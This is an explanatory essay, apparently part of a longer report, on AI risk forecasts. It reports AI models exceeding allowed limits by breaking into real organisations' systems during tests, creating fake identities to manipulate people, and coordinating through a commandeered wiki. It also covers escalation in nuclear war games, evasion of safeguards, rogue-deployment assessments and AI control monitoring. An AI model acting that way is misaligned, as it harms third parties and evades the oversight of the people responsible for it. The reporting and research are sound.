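Leaders' reliance on AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan or a border more violent. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied this risk by having five language models play governments in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in that study tended to escalate and build up arms, sometimes suddenly, and that none de-escalated over a simulation.

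The largest recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and notified only the player whose action it had changed.

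At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. This may be the most worrying result for governments that want advice from AI. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which an adviser that never suggests concessions would not have proposed.

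The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the game's setup. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. A government that tested a model only in open-ended scenarios could therefore think it far more cautious than it is. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, though, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

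These results are weak evidence about how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Every game had a winner, which gives a player little reason to compromise, and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. In games, where nobody dies, people also launch missiles that they would never launch in real life. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive.

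The models also differ a great deal. In another test, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Payne ran all his games in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, and models can express different values in different languages. An average over three models from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the system that a particular government might use.

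A leader would also have to follow AI advice for it to start a nuclear war. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that armed forces already use such models to support decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still shape what those humans believe. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had his own reasons to doubt the system, but an officer who had seen a much better one prove right hundreds of times might trust it.

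### What AI weapons have changed so far

Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine. In February 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. At the time, soldiers steered most of these drones by remote control, and many never reached a target because of jamming or pilot error. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported that using software to steer a drone's final approach raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit would require about one drone instead of seven.

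Making targets cheaper to hit helps both sides, so it doesn't necessarily favour the attacker. Azerbaijan used drones effectively when it took territory in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, but in Ukraine drones have made it very dangerous to cross open ground, and the front has moved slowly. Fearon guesses that AGI would also favour defenders, because attackers have to leave cover. He also expects that better hacking would make generals less sure that their own systems will work, which could discourage them from starting a war. Surprise attacks may be an exception. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and hit bombers at several air bases, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Better automation could make raids like that easier to organise.

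AI has also sped up the choice of targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used the system as a list of people to attack and said analysts check each target independently. If the report is accurate, human approval can become a formality when a machine produces names faster than people can examine them.

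This is evidence about how AI changes wars that have already begun. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza began for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither shows that having AI makes leaders more tempted to go to war. The more dramatic changes may also be some way off. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that large swarms of autonomous drones would probably transform warfare over the next several decades.

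### How likely is a war over AI?

Very few people have published a probability that a race to AGI would lead to war. Burdette and Demelash call it "low" without giving a number, and most numerical forecasts of war don't separate AI from other causes. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people in one event before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Those figures cover every cause, so the risk from AI alone must be smaller, unless the forecasters underestimated it.

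A forecaster could estimate the chance of war by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. For illustration, a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, a 30% chance that one nuclear power would then believe a rival was about to gain lasting dominance, and a 5% chance that this belief would lead to open war give a 0.75% chance overall. Raising the last figure to 20% gives 3%. All these inputs are invented. The last one matters most, but history offers only a handful of loosely similar cases for estimating it.

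No well-known forecast of a war caused by AI has come due, so nobody can say whether the people who make these forecasts are well calibrated. *AI 2027* will provide a small test in February 2027, when China steals an American company's best model in its scenario. Even that may be hard to score, because the company may not notice such a theft, and a government that does may not disclose it.

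## How strong is the evidence for mass harm?

AI could also kill large numbers of people without a war between states, through a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI systems. Researchers have run randomised trials on biology, and AI has already broken into real companies' computers. The case for loss of control still rests mostly on argument.

### Biological attack: what experts expected

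The largest study of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

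A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a risk of 1.5% a year to about 14%. Taken literally, these figures mean o3's test result should have made experts far more worried, but it apparently didn't. Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The two groups weren't the same, so the results don't show that individuals contradicted themselves. A possible reason for the unchanged median is that people who imagine an AI that beats virologists picture one that is formidable in every other way too, and are less impressed by the real one.

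*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes another approach, building its estimate from parts using historical cases and expert judgment. It concludes that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimate depends on whether AI gives people that ability, which the trials try to measure.

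### Trials with novices

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT warned that chatbots would make "pandemic-class agents widely accessible", but they had not compared chatbots with an ordinary internet search. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a later RAND study that made this comparison. It had 45 participants, and the teams with AI did not write significantly better attack plans than the teams with only internet access. By December 2024, every study with such a comparison had found no significant increase in risk.

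Newer models help novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments up to 13 hours per problem. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

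Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, working in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was success at three core tasks that stand in for making a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

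That interval includes a large benefit from AI. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. The participants with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62), though they chose this analysis after the trial. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

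Forecasters had expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more. The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey was a 27% success rate with AI, and virologists predicted 40%. Experts on biological risk had earlier underestimated AI, which passed the written test years before they expected. After seeing the laboratory result, the forecasters lowered their median probability of an outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

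They may have lowered it too soon. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique were therefore caused by the models' advice, and a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. The forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% with 2026 models.

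Even a clear success in such a trial would not show that the participants could cause mass harm, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and the participants did not have to avoid the police. But novices may be the wrong people to study. Trained biologists need less help and could do more with it, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested them.

### Why companies tightened their safeguards

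Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions against biological misuse in 2025 without definitive evidence that their models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter protections, it called them "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). The company could not show that the model was dangerous, but could no longer rule it out. In its own trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, and those with Claude scored about two and a half times as high as those without. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other companies it covers. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July.

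Anthropic now gives stronger reasons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei cites "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and attempts at misuse that the company has blocked. The blocked cases are hard to interpret. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, scientists got around the company's ban on users from certain countries and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application. Anthropic banned the accounts but is unsure what the scientists were trying to do. They may have hidden the purpose of their research because it was for a weapon, or because they weren't allowed to have accounts.

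### Cyberattack: real break-ins, limited damage

Cyber capability is easier to demonstrate, because an AI can break into a computer without a laboratory. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws by April 2026, and in tests that summer, models from several companies broke into systems unrelated to the tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

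The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in a test it had deliberately connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, adds that agents in this test created fake human identities to manipulate people. He also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks.

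Companies have disagreed, even with themselves, about what this behaviour means. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as a configuration mistake, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, but also "motivated reasoning" by the models and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The configuration mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on when there were signs that the systems were real.

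These incidents affected a handful of organisations, and nobody has reported a death or injury from any of them. Much larger cyberattacks haven't killed people on a large scale either. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The same year, the WannaCry attack forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but a later study found no rise in deaths. A cyberattack that killed thousands would probably have to cut off something essential, such as power, for longer than people could manage without it.

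The small amount of damage so far is only partly reassuring, because few attackers have had the best models. Anthropic (2026) reports on the misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations. All but one of the cases involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. The test incidents, by contrast, involved models running without their usual safeguards, and they show what such models can do even when the person using them isn't trying to cause harm.

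### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for extinction

The most confident prediction of mass harm is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if any company or government builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't say when this will happen. Their conclusion depends on five premises, and each has serious critics.

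Predictions of AI catastrophe start from the claim that AI can become so much more capable than humanity that we could not compete with it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence brings that much power, because some things are hard to predict or control however clever one is. They expected AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems already match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which weakens the forecasting example but not the broader point about power.

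The book then argues that developers can't choose what an AI wants. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. Critics answer that AI developers have far more control than evolution did, since they can pick the training data, look inside the model and retrain it when it misbehaves. Models also learn human values from human writing, and mostly do what people ask. The 2026 break-ins fit neither argument well. The models ignored limits their makers wanted them to respect, but they did so to complete the task they had been given, not to pursue some strange goal of their own.

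Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everybody because it would have other uses for the planet and would not want humans to build a rival. Paul Christiano has objected that keeping humanity alive would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, so even slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them. This is a good argument against the claim that extinction is certain, but many people could still die in the takeover, and the survivors would no longer control their future.

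The argument also assumes that humanity would lose the fight, even though humans would have other AIs on their side. Researchers in a field called AI control design systems in which weaker, trusted models check the work of stronger ones, so that a stronger model can misbehave only by getting past its monitors. This depends on the AIs not cooperating against people. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki cooperated without permission, though only to solve their tasks.

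Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity gets a single attempt, because nobody can safely test whether an AI that could take over will choose to. The philosopher William MacAskill has criticised the book for assuming a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems, and use those systems to help. This seems to be the most important objection, but it is weaker if AI research has accelerated, because developers will have less time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives.

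If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). At 95% each, it has a 77% chance. Yudkowsky has fairly warned that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and underestimating the probability of each. But near-certainty about the conclusion still requires near-certainty about every premise, and the objections are too strong to justify that, though none shows that the risk is small.

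### METR's judgment of current models

Researchers can more easily investigate whether today's models could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

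In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing.

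Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

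A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also judged the risk low, partly because that year's models were not capable enough. That reason weakens as models improve, so someone who expects AGI in 2027 should take almost no comfort from METR's judgment, though someone who expects it in 2050 can take a good deal.

### Estimates of extinction

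Several groups have collected numerical estimates of the risk over longer periods. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked three versions of the question, each to different researchers. The 2022 forecasting tournament included both superforecasters and AI experts.

| Group | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
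| AI researchers | The same, through human inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
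| Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% |

The researchers' answers can't all be right. They gave extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI twice the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, which includes loss of control. The respondents probably had no precise number in mind. Their figures also include disempowerment, which people could survive, so comparing their 5% directly with the superforecasters' 0.38% exaggerates the disagreement. The fairest comparison is between the two groups in the tournament, who answered the same question and still differed eightfold. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups nevertheless considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

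Nobody can score these estimates yet, and waiting until 2100 won't help much. If humanity is still here then, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally would favour the superforecasters by only about 51 to 49. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the estimates. The tournament's organisers tried to address this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. That encourages careful answers, but it measures agreement, and forecasters who agree can all be wrong.

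### Earlier alarms

Warnings about lesser harms have come true. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". No wave of harm followed. People did later use much better models to fill the internet with junk and commit fraud, so the fear about the technology was sensible, even though it was wrong about GPT-2.

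Fears about the elections of 2024 were more widespread. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, in large part because of AI. Before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. But Meta said that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers found around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. No deepfake is known to have changed the result of a major election. Fraud was the bigger problem. Early that year, criminals used a faked video call to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

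These examples are a reason to distrust predictions that a particular model or year will bring disaster. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the predicted harms were new versions of problems people were already used to handling.

### When a warning leads to precautions

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it, and effective precautions leave little evidence about whether they were needed. Suppose a pessimist thinks a technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if nobody takes precautions, and an optimist thinks 5%. If nobody takes any and no disaster happens, an observer who trusted them equally should now favour the optimist by 66 to 34. If precautions remove 90% of the risk, the pessimist puts the chance of no disaster at 95% and the optimist at 99.5%, so the same outcome favours the optimist by only 51 to 49.

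Forecasters can limit the problem by stating in advance the probability of harm both with and without safeguards. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If a pessimist gives only the higher number and no epidemic occurs, the pessimist can credit the safeguards and an optimist can call them a waste. But safeguards can also divert users' questions to a weaker model. When Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, the number of biology questions diverted this way fell by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

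Otherwise, the best evidence comes from cases where the precautions were missing. GPT-2 is a fairly clear one, because OpenAI eventually released it in full and the predicted harm didn't follow. In the 2024 elections, ChatGPT refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, but other image generators had no such rule, so the refusals can't explain much of the calm. The evidence from biology is less clear. The Next Web reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on 133 million conversations with its contractors. No known attack resulted. But contractors paid to improve a company's models are unlikely to include many terrorists, so the lapse is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the same access.

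## Why do informed people still disagree?

Forecasters who have read the same METR reports and seen the same job figures still give dates decades apart. Much of the gap comes from the evidence they start with. Some start with the details of AI progress, such as time horizons, computing power and how much AI research is now done by AI. Others start with how long electricity, computers and the internet took to change the economy. The two groups can agree about the technology. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe "economic skeptics" who may expect AGI fairly soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

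### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that inventing methods faster does little to speed up the stages that follow: companies building products with those methods, people deciding to use the products, and organisations making the slower changes needed to benefit fully. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little.

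Electric power is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because it must learn much of what it needs from the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess in hours by playing against itself. But self-driving cars took more than two decades of work, because developers could put them on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Much of the knowledge within a firm is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

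Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Their view therefore doesn't shift with the news, but it is also hard to test, because they count only AI's effects on the world as evidence and expect those to take decades. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail, which the *AI 2027* team considers a weakness.

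### The reply from the *AI 2027* team

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts that were slow to adopt complex prediction software. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both sides can be right about these figures. A doctor who checks treatment plans with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes but still see the same number of patients.

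The reply is stronger on AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project also denies that the history of self-driving cars shows a fixed limit on the speed of progress. Some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so a machine that learned as efficiently wouldn't need two decades. That is a fair answer about driving, but some delays don't depend on how well anyone learns, such as the wait for a trial that follows patients for five years.

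*AI is not normal technology*, a response on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI normal. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show when the gradual period would end.

### Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil reaches fairly long timelines by studying AI itself. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. He noted that most people would consider even this estimate aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus thinks transformative AI might be more than 100 years away.

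Erdil saw no trend that would lead AI to automate everything within two or three years. He doubted that better software alone, without many more chips, could set off an intelligence explosion. He also expected trouble from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date in 2025 for American economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060, at least ten years after his date for the automation of remote work.

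Doubts about today's AI aren't enough to support a long timeline, though. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns against judging AI's future effects by its present abilities. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency before a machine could take over a task. AI that learns from data made that assumption obsolete.

### What each side has said since 2025

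In November 2025, authors from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. In July 2025, some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

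Both camps also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 count as science, both were wrong. Lifland and colleagues have also abandoned the shared date and now forecast 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position less. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends their framework, but says it applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational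 change will limit its effects. Their view is now easier to test than in 2025, though Narayanan also denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Erdil now disagrees with Kokotajlo less than their forecast dates suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50% and no such explosion happens before 2029, someone who had trusted them equally should favour Erdil by only 62 to 38. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both think an early explosion is likely enough that the world needs a serious plan.

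### A structured debate about risk

Sarma and colleagues point out that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the disagreement more closely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a debate among 22 people. The worried participants were all specialists, while the unworried ones were mainly superforecasters. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

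At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the unworried group's was 0.12%. Neither had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling a top crux would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

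Probability theory helps to explain why evidence has so little effect. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose both groups instead see evidence only five times more likely in the dangerous world, and interpret it the same way. The worried group should go from 20% to 56%, and the unworried group from 0.12% to 0.6%. The gap in percentage points would grow even though neither group had reasoned badly.

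The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast change would come. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise.

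### Do short timelines come from a social circle?

Some critics attribute short timelines to forecasters' social circles. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", and call its continuing influence a scandal. An idea from a novel can still be true, so its origin is weak evidence against it. A more useful criticism is that the rationalist and effective altruist communities attract people who already expect AGI soon, and that their members copy a few respected forecasters and depend on the same funders.

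There is some evidence that forecasting groups are self-selected. In Armstrong's old collection of predictions, people who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect community rather than expertise. But people also join a community because its arguments convinced them, and those arguments may be good.

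Copying matters because it makes agreement less informative. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is about as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5, 20 forecasters provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it could be high. Sarma and colleagues find few independent forecasting models, most of them built by a single team or person. In November, Mowshowitz collected new timelines from several people who were reacting to the same METR report. They may all have been right to react, but if METR is wrong, their forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. The groups also share people. Nikola Jurkovic, for example, co-wrote the *AI 2027* timeline model and later worked at METR.

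The funding overlaps too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employed Cotra in 2020 and has funded Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. But Epoch AI published Erdil's case for long timelines, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' very low estimates of risk. The money probably had more influence on which questions researchers studied than on which answers they reached. None of this evidence measures how much friends or funders influence forecasts.

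The best reply to the charge is that these communities recognised the pace of AI progress early. A bias towards fast progress should have made their forecasts of AI's abilities too fast, but most were too slow, including those of Todd and Cotra. *AI 2027* is an exception, since events have mostly lagged behind it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but they say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. The communities have therefore earned more trust in their forecasts of AI's abilities than in their forecasts of its effects on society.

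### Who gains from a forecast?

Company leaders have a more direct interest in short timelines, because investors pay for expected growth. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms investing most often make the boldest forecasts, so their investment isn't independent evidence for those forecasts. The investment may not even show what the firms believe. A company that sees only a 10% chance of AGI, but would lose $1 trillion in value if a rival built it first, could reasonably spend up to $100 billion to avoid falling behind.

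Statements that could harm the speaker deserve more weight. Amodei's warnings invite regulation, but they also advertise how powerful his products are. Anthropic's statement in a securities filing that its progress might soon double is better evidence than a remark on a podcast, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

Sceptics also have careers to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that *AI as Normal Technology* quickly became the most influential thing either had done, and they are turning it into a book. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising today's AI. Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, and he left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative. Erdil's company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI, and may benefit if people believe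 automation will require a lot of this work.

A forecaster with an interest in a conclusion can still be right, but errors that consistently favour the forecaster are a reason for suspicion. The best-known failed forecasts by company leaders set dates that were too early, and Marcus's worst forecast about mathematics was too pessimistic. Both errors suited the people who made them. Cotra and Todd erred in the opposite direction from the bias that critics allege.

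### What bets reveal

Forecasters who bet on their predictions lose money if they are wrong, but the terms of a bet are often weaker evidence of their beliefs than they seem. In a bet that is still open, Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed at the end of 2024 on ten tasks, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Based on the money alone, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought AI had at least a 91% chance (20/22) of succeeding. But he may also have valued the publicity, or not have minded giving to charity.

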